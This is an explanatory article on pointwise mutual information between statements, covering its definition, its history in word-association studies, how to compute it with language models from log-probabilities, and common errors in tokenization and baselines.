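# Pointwise mutual information between statements in language models

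## What does pointwise mutual information measure?

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a measure of association between two particular outcomes, such as two words or two sentences. It compares how probable one of them is after the other with how probable it is on its own. Take this pair:

- x: The bakery on Mill Street caught fire last night.
- y: Firefighters needed three hours to put out the blaze.

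The sentence y is unlikely by itself but much less surprising after x, and PMI measures the difference. Suppose y has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ by itself and 2⁻³⁵ after x. Then x makes y 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times more probable, and the PMI of the pair is 15 bits. From here on, x is the conditioning statement and y is the target statement.

### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

The probabilities of whole sentences come, these days, from a language model: a program that gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, introduce the idea with the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", which "blue" or "clear" might well continue and "refrigerator" probably would not. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, each one conditional on everything before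 it, gives the probability of the text:

p(text) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

These products shrink very fast, so it is easier to work with logarithms. The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(y) = −log p(y)

A certain outcome has a surprisal of zero. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. In the bakery example, y has a surprisal of 50 bits alone and 35 bits after x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

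Surprisal belongs to a single outcome. Entropy, which comes from the founding paper of information theory, Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), belongs to a whole distribution. It is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by how often it happens:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because most tosses give the expected result.

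Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when the outcomes come from one source, p, and the probabilities come from a model of that source, q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

If a model treats the coin that lands heads nine times in ten as fair, its cross-entropy is 1 bit per toss, about half a bit more than the coin's entropy. A model that expects tails nine times in ten has a cross-entropy of about 3 bits per toss. No model's cross-entropy can be lower than the entropy of the source. For a text, the cross-entropy is the total surprisal of the tokens divided by their number, which people who train language models call the loss per token.

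A cross-entropy is hard to interpret on its own. In lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course, Lascarides gives the example of a model with a cross-entropy of 5.2 on some corpus (a collection of texts) and says there is no way to tell whether that is good. The model may be poor, or the text may be hard to predict, as academic prose is compared with casual speech. PMI partly avoids this problem by taking the difference between two surprisals of the same y, because whatever makes y hard to predict in general affects both.

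### The definition

PMI has three equal forms:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x | y) / p(x) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that both x and y occur. If they were independent, that probability would be p(x) p(y), so the form with the joint probability compares the actual probability of both occurring with the probability expected by chance. The conditional forms follow because p(x, y) equals both p(x) p(y | x) and p(y) p(x | y), so a factor cancels in each case. The form with p(y | x) matters most for language models. It equals log p(y | x) − log p(y), which is the surprisal of y alone minus the surprisal of y after x.

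PMI is therefore also symmetric, meaning that x raises the probability of y by the same factor as y raises the probability of x. This holds for true probabilities, but a language model's estimates may not be symmetric.

A positive PMI means that x and y occur together more often than they would by chance, zero means that they are independent, and a negative PMI means that x makes y less probable. PMI has no lower limit, since two outcomes that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity. Its upper limit is the surprisal of the less surprising outcome. A sentence with a surprisal of 8 bits cannot have a PMI of more than 8 bits with anything, because another outcome can at most make the sentence certain.

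Mutual information is the average of PMI over all pairs of outcomes, each weighted by how often the pair occurs:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) PMI(x, y)

A made-up climate shows the difference. Half of the mornings are cloudy, and it rains on 30% of days.

| Morning | Later | Probability | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloudy | rain | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| clear | rain | 0.05 | −1.58 |
| cloudy | dry | 0.25 | −0.49 |
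| clear | dry | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The weighted average of the four PMI values is 0.15 bits, which is how much seeing the morning sky reduces the entropy of the afternoon's weather. This average can never be negative, although two of the values are. PMI itself applies to a single pair of outcomes x and y, such as a cloudy morning and a rainy afternoon.

The term "mutual information" has caused confusion because it has been used for both the pointwise quantity and its average. Robert Fano, who defined the pointwise quantity in a 1961 textbook on information theory, called it "mutual information" and called the average its expectation. Most later writers use "mutual information" for the average and "pointwise mutual information" for Fano's quantity. The IEEE Information Theory Society still defines mutual information as the pointwise quantity and calls the average "average mutual information."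 Readers of older papers need to check the formula to see which quantity is meant.

### Word associations and rare events

PMI came into the study of language through dictionary-making. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) used it to measure which words go together. The standard source at the time was a study in which a few thousand people each wrote down the word that came to mind after each of 200 prompts. Church and Hanks used newswire text instead. They estimated p(x) and p(y) by dividing each word's count by the corpus size, and p(x, y) by counting how often y followed x within a window of five words. In 15 million words from the Associated Press, "doctors" and "nurses" scored 10.7 bits, while "doctors" and "is" scored 0.93. As a very rough rule, pairs above 3 bits tended to be interesting.

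For common word pairs, pointwise mutual information is fairly steady across corpora. "Set" followed by "off" scored 6.1 bits using an earlier linguist's counts from mainly British text, and 6.2 bits in 44 million words of 1988 newswire. Church and Hanks got 6.0 bits from the 1987 newswire in the 1989 conference version of their work.

Their measure, the association ratio, differs slightly from PMI. It keeps word order, so "doctors" before "nurses" (99 times in the 1988 corpus) and "nurses" before "doctors" (10 times) count separately. The five-word window also gives each pair several chances to match, which inflates every score by 2 bits without a correction. The correction can change a score's sign. For "a" followed by "doctors", the score drops from 0.96, a weak attraction, to −1.04, a mild avoidance.

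Counting runs into real trouble with rare words. Take a corpus of 1,000,000 positions and two words that occur once each, side by side. Each has a probability of one in a million, and so does the pair, which gives

log₂ [ 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶) ] = log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits.

Now take two words that occur 1,000 times each, and 500 of those times together:

log₂ [ 0.0005 / (0.001 × 0.001) ] = log₂ 500 ≈ 9.0 bits.

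The pair that occurs together once scores more than twice as high as the pair that occurs together 500 times, even though the single occurrence may well be an accident and the 500 are strong evidence that the words belong together.

Rare pairs get high PMI scores partly because their probabilities are estimated badly. A word seen once must have some neighbour, and if that neighbour is also rare, the pair scores high even if the pairing is chance. Manning and Schütze (1999), in the textbook chapter *Collocations*, ranked word pairs that occurred once in a set of 1,000 newspaper documents, and "Schwartz eschews" came first with 16.95 bits. A corpus about 23 times as large helped only a little, because six of the ten pairs on their list still occurred just once. Church and Hanks had discarded every pair with a count of five or less, a threshold they called arbitrary.

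PMI can be higher for rarer words even when the counts are accurate. If a word x appears only with y, their PMI is log 1/p(y), which grows as y gets rarer. "Ayatollah Ruhollah" scores 18.38 bits in Manning and Schütze's corpus of 14 million words, where "Ruhollah" occurs 20 times, always after "Ayatollah". The score would be 6.6 bits lower if both words were a hundred times as common and "Ruhollah" still always followed "Ayatollah". So a PMI near zero is good evidence of independence at any frequency, while the size of a large PMI depends on how rare the words are. This makes sense in terms of surprisal, since a rare word has more surprisal to remove. It is a problem only when PMI is used to rank associations by strength.

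Even with plenty of data, the reduction in surprisal may not be what one wants to measure. Manning and Schütze compared candidate French partners for the English word "house" in translated debates of the Canadian parliament. The right answer is "chambre", but "communes" got the higher PMI, 4.2 against 4.1, because "house" appeared in 92% of the English sentences whose French had "communes" and in 87% of those whose French had "chambre". PMI does not account for the fact that most occurrences of "house" had no "communes" in the corresponding French sentence.

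### Positive and normalised PMI

People who work with word counts have adjusted the formula in several ways. Positive PMI replaces every negative value with zero:

PPMI(x, y) = max( PMI(x, y), 0 )

Positive PMI replaces negative values with zero because word counts are rarely large enough to make those values reliable. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the example of two words that each have a probability of one in a million. Chance alone would bring them together once in 10¹² positions, so only an enormous corpus could show that they meet less often than that. Zero also replaces the value of minus infinity for pairs that never occur. This does not solve the rare-event problem, which affects positive values, so the pair of words that each occur once still has a PMI of 19.9 bits.

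Normalised PMI, which the linguist Gerlof Bouma proposed, divides by the surprisal of the pair:

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / ( −log p(x, y) )

The result is 1 when the words occur only together, 0 when they are independent, and −1 in the limit when they never meet. In the corpus of 1,000,000 positions it gives:

| Count of x | Count of y | Count together | PMI (bits) | Normalised PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
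| 1 | 1 | 1 | 19.9 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 9.0 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

This gives inseparable pairs the same score whatever their frequency, which is an improvement, but the accidental pair is still at the top. Role and Nadif (2011) found the same on a larger scale in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*. They ranked 70,922 word pairs from the French Wikipedia by PMI and by normalised PMI, and the two rankings were nearly the same. The French words for "song" and "single" occur together about nine times as often as those for "mushroom" and "basidiomycota" (a division of fungi), yet the fungi pair still had the higher normalised PMI, 0.92 against 0.91.

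One stronger correction is to cube the joint probability inside the logarithm. This changed the top partner of "football" from "midfielder" to "league", replacing a bias toward specific words with one toward general words. The textbook appendix describes a gentler correction, which raises the counts of context words to the power 0.75 before turning them into probabilities. This makes rare words look a little more common than they are, which lowers their scores.

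### From counts to language models

Counting cannot estimate pointwise mutual information between whole sentences. Almost any sentence of ordinary length is missing from almost any corpus, so the count of y and the joint count of x and y are both zero, and the ratio is undefined. Estimating the probability of an unseen sentence requires some structure that relates it to words already seen.

Yuret (1998), in *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction*, took an intermediate step by modeling sentences using the mutual information between linked words. The program started without a grammar or dictionary and read 100 million words of newswire, linking the words in each sentence that had the highest mutual information and learning from the links it had made. By the end, 60% of the links it drew between content words (such as nouns and verbs) were correct, and it found half of the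 links it should have found. It could determine that the statue is not what is flying in "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York". Its probabilities were still based on pairs of words.

Neural language models can be used to estimate PMI even for sentences that nobody has written before. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) describes how early work on the plausibility of phrases relied on word counts and PMI, while recent work uses large neural models that take in word sequences of any length. Such a model gives every string some probability, so both p(y | x) and p(y) are defined for new sentences. The resulting PMI score is an estimate that depends on the model as well as the sentences. It avoids the errors that come from relying on counts, but a model can also be wrong about rare text, and the score still cannot exceed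 the surprisal of y.

The probabilities are also probabilities of text, whether they come from counts or from a neural network. In Porada's example, a person breathing is a more plausible event than a person dying, but a person dying is more likely to appear in print because writers rarely report breathing. Dividing by p(y) corrects for how often writers mention y in general, but not for what they leave out after a particular x, so an obvious consequence of x can get a lower score than a newsworthy one.

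## How is it computed for two statements with a language model?

A PMI score comes from running a language model over y twice, once after a prompt that contains x and once after a prompt that does not, and comparing the results.

### The procedure

1. Write a template, which is a fixed piece of text with a slot for x. The template with x in the slot is the conditioned prompt. The template with the slot empty, or with a neutral phrase in it, is the baseline prompt.
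2. Split y into tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ with the model's own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Use the same n tokens in both runs.
3. Feed the model the conditioned prompt followed by the tokens of y.
4. Read the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that the model gave to each token of y after everything before it. Add up these n numbers, leaving out the tokens of the prompt. The sum is log p(y | x).
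5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the baseline prompt. The sum is log p(y).
6. Subtract the second sum from the first. The result, log p(y | x) − log p(y), is the PMI score.

Each sum needs only one pass over the prompt and y, with no text generation, because the model makes a prediction at every position. The prediction for a token comes from the position before it, so the first token of the whole input gets no score. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) applies the procedure to plagiarism by comparing how well a model predicts a document with and without a possible source in front of it. Its scores are in nats.

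Templates vary a lot. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) scored 10,000 pairs of user prompts and responses with several hundred chat models in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. Chat models expect special markers around each turn, so they put x in the user's turn and y in the model's reply. For the baseline, they kept the markers and left the user's turn empty.

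*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) measures how informative a peer review of a scientific paper is by how much it helps a model predict another reviewer's comments on the same paper. The prompt template tells the model that it is the second reviewer and gives the first reviewer's judgments, x, under a heading. The baseline prompt has "Not Available" under that heading instead. Leaving the space empty can give a different score for the same pair.

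Computing PMI takes one more run than using only log p(y | x), because it also needs the baseline log p(y). The baseline is the same for every x, so scoring one y against 100 different x takes 101 runs.

### The link to cross-entropy

The PMI score can also be computed from the loss per token, which is the cross-entropy of a text. For y after the conditioned prompt, this loss is

L(conditioned) = −(1/n) × [ log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) ]

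The sum in square brackets is log p(y | x), so log p(y | x) = −n × L(conditioned). In the same way, log p(y) = −n × L(baseline). Subtracting gives

PMI score = n × [ L(baseline) − L(conditioned) ]

The PMI score is therefore the number of tokens in y times the drop in loss when x is in the prompt. The drop alone is the per-token score.

### An example, token by token

Here is a pair of statements with invented numbers:

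- x: Heavy rain flooded the football pitch on Saturday morning.
- y: The referee postponed the match until Sunday afternoon.

The template contains nothing but x, so the baseline prompt is empty. Suppose that the tokenizer splits y into nine tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop, and that the loss on y is 3.2 nats per token at baseline and 2.5 nats with x. Then

PMI score = 9 × (3.2 − 2.5) = 6.3 nats

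That is 9.1 bits. Since e⁶·³ is about 545, x makes y about 545 times more probable, raising its probability from about 3 in 10 trillion to about 1.7 in 10 billion. That is still very low. Most exact sentences are improbable even when they fit the context perfectly, because the text could continue in so many other ways.

By the chain rule, which makes the probability of y a product over its tokens, the PMI score is a sum with one term per token:

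PMI score = Σ [ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) − log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ]

Each term is the surprisal of the token at baseline minus its surprisal with x. For the football example, the nine terms might look like this (also invented, in nats):

| Token of y | Surprisal at baseline | Surprisal with x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| referee | 8.6 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| postponed | 7.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
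| the | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| match | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| until | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| Sunday | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| afternoon | 2.9 | 3.1 | −0.2 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Total | 28.8 | 22.5 | 6.3 |

Two words, "referee" and "postponed", account for 5.1 of the 6.3 nats. Some tokens become slightly less likely with x, which is normal even when the total is clearly positive.

The word "match" gets only 0.2 nats, although x is about a football pitch, because "The referee postponed the" already makes "match" likely in both runs. A per-token term measures what x adds to the earlier words of y, so the first word that x helps to predict tends to have the largest term. If y had been "The match is now on Sunday", "match" would probably have had a large term.

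*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) uses the breakdown to find the minority of words that cannot be translated without looking at earlier sentences. The researchers trained a small translation model for each of 14 languages on transcripts of TED talks. They then scored each word of the human translations by comparing its probability with and without the preceding sentences, and looked for patterns among the highest-scoring words.

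One pattern was formality. English "your" can be "votre" or "ta" in French, depending on how formally the speaker addresses the other person, and an earlier "votre" shows which to expect. Other patterns involved past-tense verbs, which have more forms in Spanish than in English, and pronouns whose gender depends on an earlier noun. People had to identify the patterns by reading the examples and working out what the high-scoring words had in common.

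### Total and per-token scores

The total for the football example is 6.3 nats, and the per-token score is 6.3 / 9 = 0.7 nats. Only the total estimates PMI as defined, so only its exponential is the number of times more probable x makes y. The per-token score helps compare statements of different lengths, but dividing by length is not always appropriate.

If we add a second sentence of 20 tokens to y that has nothing to do with x, each new token has a difference of about zero, so the total stays at 6.3 nats while the per-token score drops from 0.7 to 0.22. In a paragraph of 100 tokens where x lowers the surprisal of each token by 0.1 nats, the total is 10 nats, more than for the football sentence, but the per-token score is only a seventh as high. Long texts have more surprisal to remove, so many weak effects can add up to a larger total than one strong effect.

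A large difference in PMI can partly reflect a difference in baseline surprisal. In data from Oyama and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained further on Tulu 3, a collection of prompts and responses, had an average PMI score of 97.3 on pairs from that collection and 45.3 on pairs from another, Infinity-Instruct. But the Tulu 3 responses also had a higher baseline surprisal, 223 compared with 130. The prompts removed 44% of the baseline surprisal for Tulu 3 and 35% for Infinity-Instruct, a much smaller gap than the one between the PMI scores.

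Multiple-choice tests for language models raise the same problem, since the options often differ in length. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note by the research group behind a popular program for running such tests, compares four ways of scoring an option:

| Score | Effect of length |
|---|---|
| Total log p(y given the question) | Favours short options, since every extra token lowers the sum |
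| The same, per token | Corrects for length, but depends on the tokenizer |
| The same, per byte | Corrects for length in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer |
| Total minus log p(y) without the question | Takes away what makes the option improbable in any case, including much of the effect of length |

The last of these is the PMI score. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI scored GPT-3 this way on three of its tests and gave no reason for choosing those three except that the method improved the results.

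Per-token PMI scores also depend on the tokenizer. If another model's tokenizer split "referee" and "postponed" into two pieces each, y would have 11 tokens. A total of 6.3 nats would then be 0.57 nats per token instead of 0.7, even though x had raised the sentence's probability by the same factor. Dividing by the sentence's 55 bytes gives 0.11 nats per byte for both models. Anyone using a ready-made tool may want to check which version it reports. The *pointwise_mutual_information* module in LM-Polygraph, a library for estimating how uncertain a model's output is, offers the token-level scores and their mean.

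### Conditional PMI

Often x and y share a context, such as a question, a document or the earlier part of a conversation. Conditional PMI measures what x adds when the model already has that context, z:

PMI(x, y | z) = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | z)

The procedure for conditional PMI is the same, except that both prompts contain z. The translation study also measured conditional PMI, since the model's input always included the source sentence (z) and only the preceding sentences (x) were added or removed.

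Conditional PMI can be much lower than plain PMI, or much higher. If z already contains everything in x that bears on y, x adds nothing and the conditional score is about zero. The opposite happens when x is only useful together with z:

- z: The meeting is on the day after Lena's birthday.
- x: Lena's birthday is on Tuesday.
- y: The meeting is on Wednesday.

The date of Lena's birthday gives almost no information about the meeting unless z is also given, in which case it determines the day of the meeting. If the model had spread its probability evenly over the seven days, x would add about 1.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 7).

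The two kinds of PMI fit together by the chain rule. The score of z and x together is the score of z alone plus the conditional score of x:

PMI((x, z), y) = PMI(z, y) + PMI(x, y | z)

The context matters in peer review because two reviews of the same paper will overlap simply by being about that paper, so one can help predict the other without containing any judgment of its own. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues therefore also computed scores with the paper's abstract as z. When they replaced human reviews with fictitious ones that a model had written from the abstract alone, the average score fell by 0.19 standard deviations without the abstract in the prompt and by 0.57 with it.

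They then scored reviews by the language models of the time on 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Reviews by Claude 3 Opus averaged 25.8 with no context and 11.5 given the abstract. When z also included a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the average was 5.9. Several large models beat the human average on the first two measures, but human reviewers scored highest on the last. The researchers guess that the models repeated points from the papers, which human reviewers tend not to do.

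### Errors that change the score

The loss that software reports often covers the whole input, so it is easy to include the tokens of x by mistake. In the football example, suppose x has 10 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats. The sum over x and y is then 52.5 nats instead of 22.5, and subtracting it from the baseline gives −23.7 instead of 6.3. This result is log p(x) + log p(y | x) − log p(y), which under true probabilities equals log p(x | y) and can never be positive. The error is harder to spot with averages. The average loss over all 19 tokens is 2.76 nats, and using it in the formula with n = 9 gives 3.9 nats, a plausible but wrong value.

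Many models have a special token that marks the start of a document. If the baseline prompt is empty, the model needs this token or some other text before y to score y's first token. In the example, leaving it out would remove the 1.9 nats of "The" from the baseline, and the score would be 4.4 even if nothing else changed. According to OpenAI's *Completions* reference page, a request without a prompt to its older text-completion service makes the model continue as if from the beginning of a new document. So an "empty" baseline measures how likely y is as the opening of a document.

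A subtler problem arises at the boundary between the prompt and y, where a tokenizer may merge the last characters of the prompt with the first characters of y. To avoid this, tokenizing the prompt and the continuation separately must produce the same tokens as tokenizing them together (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Are you going to finish that?*). In their example, the prompt is "natural language processin" and the continuation is "g". A small Llama model gives the whole string a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ when "processing" is one token, and 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the prompt ends before the "g". The model has learned that "processing" comes as a single token, so after the pieces "process" and "in" it gives "g" a probability of only 0.002. The two log probabilities for the whole string differ by about 17 nats, nearly three times the score of the football example.

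In English, ending the prompt with a complete word and no space after it is usually enough, because the space normally belongs to the next token. This can fail in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. With the tokenizers tested, 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. Splitting the text at such a boundary made the correct next token about 1,800 times less probable on average for a 32-billion-parameter model, and larger models were not generally less affected. Part of the error may cancel in the subtraction if both prompts end the same way, but all of it goes into the score if only one prompt has the problem.

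A single space can affect the results. *Mind the Gap* (2025) looks at multiple-choice tests in which the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model's prediction is the most probable letter. The letter D with a leading space is a different token from D without one, and published studies differ in which one they score. Across 15 models, the choice changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed which model ranked first. The paper recommends keeping the space with the letter.

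The same thing can happen to y. Its first token is " The" with a space after x, but normally "The" without one at the start of a document. Using different tokens breaks step 2 of the procedure. Using " The" in both runs lowers the baseline probability of y, since documents rarely begin with a space, and so raises the PMI score for reasons unrelated to x. A simple solution is to put the same short text, such as a heading, directly before y in both prompts.

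The prompts should also differ only in x. If the conditioned prompt were "Here is a sports report. Heavy rain flooded the football pitch on Saturday morning." and the baseline prompt were empty, the words "sports report" would make "referee" more likely, and that effect would be wrongly attributed to x. The introductory sentence has to be in both prompts or in neither. Both runs should also use the same model, because with two models some of the difference would come from the models and not from the context. The translation researchers therefore used a single model, trained with zero to three preceding sentences.

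Technical settings can also shift the score. Some software truncates long inputs, which can remove part of x without warning. Oyama and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16, a number format that uses less memory but can only represent steps of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Rounding of that size hardly matters for a score of 97, but it could for a score near zero. The team also raised the lowest 2% of log-probabilities to a fixed floor, separately for log p(y | x) and log p(y), to limit the influence of extreme values. This lowers the PMI score when only log p(y) is below the floor.

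### Access to token probabilities

The method needs log-probabilities for tokens that the user supplies, not just for tokens that the model generates. These are easy to get from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In vLLM, a widely used program for running such models, the prompt_logprobs setting returns log-probabilities for every token of the prompt, so the user can include y in the prompt. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* describes a similar method for models on a server. The server must be able to return the input text with its log-probabilities, and the user needs a copy of the tokenizer to identify which tokens belong to y.

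Commercial services often provide less access to log-probabilities. OpenAI's reference for its chat service describes a log-probability option that covers only output tokens. According to *LLMbench* (2026), Google's Gemini models also return log-probabilities, but Anthropic's Claude models did not as of April 2026. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that newer families of closed models increasingly restrict log-probabilities, and that some services now list fewer of the most probable tokens at each position.

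One could feed y to such a service one token at a time and look up each next token in the list of most probable ones, but the tokens that matter most are often too improbable to be on the list. In the football example, "referee" contributes more to the score than any other word, and its baseline probability is about 1 in 5,400.

The workarounds measure something else or take far more computation. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) used a yes-or-no question to ask two GPT-4o models whether the context supports a statement. The score was log P(yes) − log P(no), with and without part of the context, which the paper says is not equivalent to scoring the statement's own tokens. Asking the model to state a probability in words also measures something different. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions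 estimating probabilities by repeated sampling. That can work for one-word answers but hardly for sentences, since the football sentence would appear about once in 6 billion samples with x in the prompt.

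## Does a positive score mean that uncertainty went down?

No, a positive PMI score means that x made one particular y more probable. Uncertainty depends on the probabilities of all possible outcomes, so it can rise even when the score is positive. People use the term "information gain" for PMI, for the reduction in uncertainty, and for two other quantities, and the four can have very different values for the same x.

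### Four meanings of "information gain"

Let Y be the set of possible outcomes and y one of them. PMI, which is log p(y | x) − log p(y), involves one x and one y.

The fall in entropy involves one x and all the outcomes. It is their entropy at baseline minus their entropy given x, and it is negative whenever x makes the outcome harder to predict:

H(Y) − H(Y | x)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the old distribution to the new one also involves one x and all the outcomes:

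KL(x) = Σ p(y | x) log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

The average PMI of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities after x, measures how much x changed the distribution, in whatever direction. It is zero if nothing changed and positive otherwise.

Mutual information, the fourth quantity, averages over every possible x as well.

Papers differ on whether "information gain" means the fall in entropy or the KL divergence. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML*, use the term for the fall in entropy and call the KL divergence "surprise". They criticise an earlier paper for calling the divergence an information gain. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes the divergence as the information gained in moving from old probabilities to new ones.

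### One example, four answers

Suppose a train is on time on 90% of days and late on 10%. A signal fails on one day in five, and on those days the train is late half the time. On all other days it is on time. Let x be the statement "A signal failed this morning". Given x, the probability that the train is on time falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the probability that it is late rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

- The PMI of x and "late" is log₂(0.5 / 0.1) = 2.32 bits.
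- The PMI of x and "on time" is log₂(0.5 / 0.9) = −0.85 bits.
- The entropy goes from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so it rises by 0.53 bits.
- The KL divergence is 0.5 × 2.32 + 0.5 × (−0.85) = 0.74 bits.

So x strongly favours "late", but a passenger who hears about the signal is less sure what will happen than before.

Mutual information requires the other days too:

| | Signal failed (20% of days) | No failure (80% of days) | Weighted average |
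|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | −0.53 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| KL divergence | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Both averages equal the mutual information, 0.27 bits, although the two quantities differ on every single day. To see why, subtract one from the other for a single x. The entropy given x cancels, which leaves

KL(x) − [ H(Y) − H(Y | x) ] = Σ [ p(y) − p(y | x) ] log p(y)

The gap is large when x moves probability toward outcomes that were unlikely at baseline. On a day with a signal failure, it is 1.27 bits. Averaging p(y | x) over all x gives p(y), so the average gap is zero. If all outcomes are equally probable at baseline, the gap is zero for every x, because log p(y) is the same for all of them.

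The average KL divergence and the average fall in entropy are guaranteed to agree only if the baseline is the average of the conditional distributions. A language model produces its baseline from a separate prompt, so the baseline may not match that average. If a model gave "late" a baseline probability of 0.2 and had all the other numbers right, the average KL divergence would be 0.32 bits and the average fall in entropy 0.52 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.27 bits.

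### Adding up evidence

The fall in entropy and the KL divergence also behave differently when evidence arrives in stages. Suppose that after the signal failure a passenger reports that the platform is still full, and this report raises the probability of "late" from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Signal failure | Full platform | Sum of the steps | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI with "late" | 2.32 | 0.85 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
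| Fall in entropy | −0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0.74 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 2.54 |

Unlike the KL divergence, PMI and the fall in entropy add up across the steps. The total fall in entropy is zero, even though the passenger has gone from 90% sure that the train would be on time to 90% sure that it would be late. Entropy depends only on how spread out the probabilities are, so replacing one confident belief with the opposite one leaves it unchanged. If the train is in fact late, the evidence improved the passenger's beliefs at both steps, including the one that raised the entropy. The same can happen in a chain of reasoning.

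No measure for a single x has all the convenient properties. According to *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), the neuroscientists DeWeese and Meister proved that, among measures that average to mutual information, the fall in entropy is the only additive one and the KL divergence is the only one that is never negative. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, points out that any weighted mix of these two also averages to mutual information, so there are infinitely many candidates.

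Bezzi gives the example of a rat running along a track divided into six positions. One cell in its brain fires at a single position and is silent at the other five. The KL divergence is highest at the active position, as common sense suggests, but the fall in entropy is lowest there. The firing rate is always zero at the silent positions but varies from run to run at the active one, so learning that the rat is there can make the rate harder to predict. Bezzi concludes that the right measure depends on the question.

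PMI has a justification separate from the averages. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) credits Woodward and Davies with deriving PMI from two axioms about how the information from individual events adds up. Fano later derived it from four postulates.

### The ceiling on PMI

The upper limit on PMI, the surprisal of the less surprising outcome, follows directly from the definition. A probability cannot be more than 1, so log p(y | x) cannot be more than 0, and

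PMI(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y) ≤ −log p(y) = surprisal(y)

In the train example, nothing can have a PMI of more than 3.32 bits with "late" or more than 0.15 bits with "on time".

If x entails y, meaning that y must be true whenever x is, then p(y | x) = 1 and the PMI is exactly at the ceiling. Its size then depends only on how unexpected y was. Take a marathon with 1,000 equally matched entrants, of whom 90% will finish:

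| x | y | Probability of y | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana won. | Ana finished. | 0.9 → 1 | 0.15 |
| Ana won. | Ana was in the top ten. | 0.01 → 1 | 6.64 |
| Ana led at the halfway point. | Ana won. | 0.001 → 0.3 | 8.23 |

The pair with the highest score is the only one in which y is still probably false given x. The size of the PMI therefore doesn't indicate whether x proves y.

Even when one statement entails another, a language model's score rarely reaches its maximum, because the model assigns probabilities to exact strings. After "Ana won the marathon", few writers would add "Ana finished the marathon", so the second sentence could become less probable and get a negative score even though it must be true. One remedy is to turn the statement into a question with a fixed set of answers, such as "Did Ana finish?" with yes and no. A good model's probability for "yes" can then get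 close to 1.

PMI also cannot exceed the surprisal of x, so if x was already certain, it cannot raise the probability of anything. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when general relativity explained it in 1915. The oddity was strong evidence for the theory, but a fact with a probability near 1 has almost no surprisal, so its PMI with any theory is at most slightly above zero.

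### Half-pointwise mutual information

A fixed set of answers also makes it possible to compute the KL divergence, which requires the probability of every outcome. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, used it to measure how far a piece of text changes a model's answer to a question. They called it half-pointwise mutual information, since it fixes x and averages over y. With the question as the shared context z, the formula is

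half-PMI(x, Y | z) = Σ p(y | x, z) log [ p(y | x, z) / p(y | z) ]

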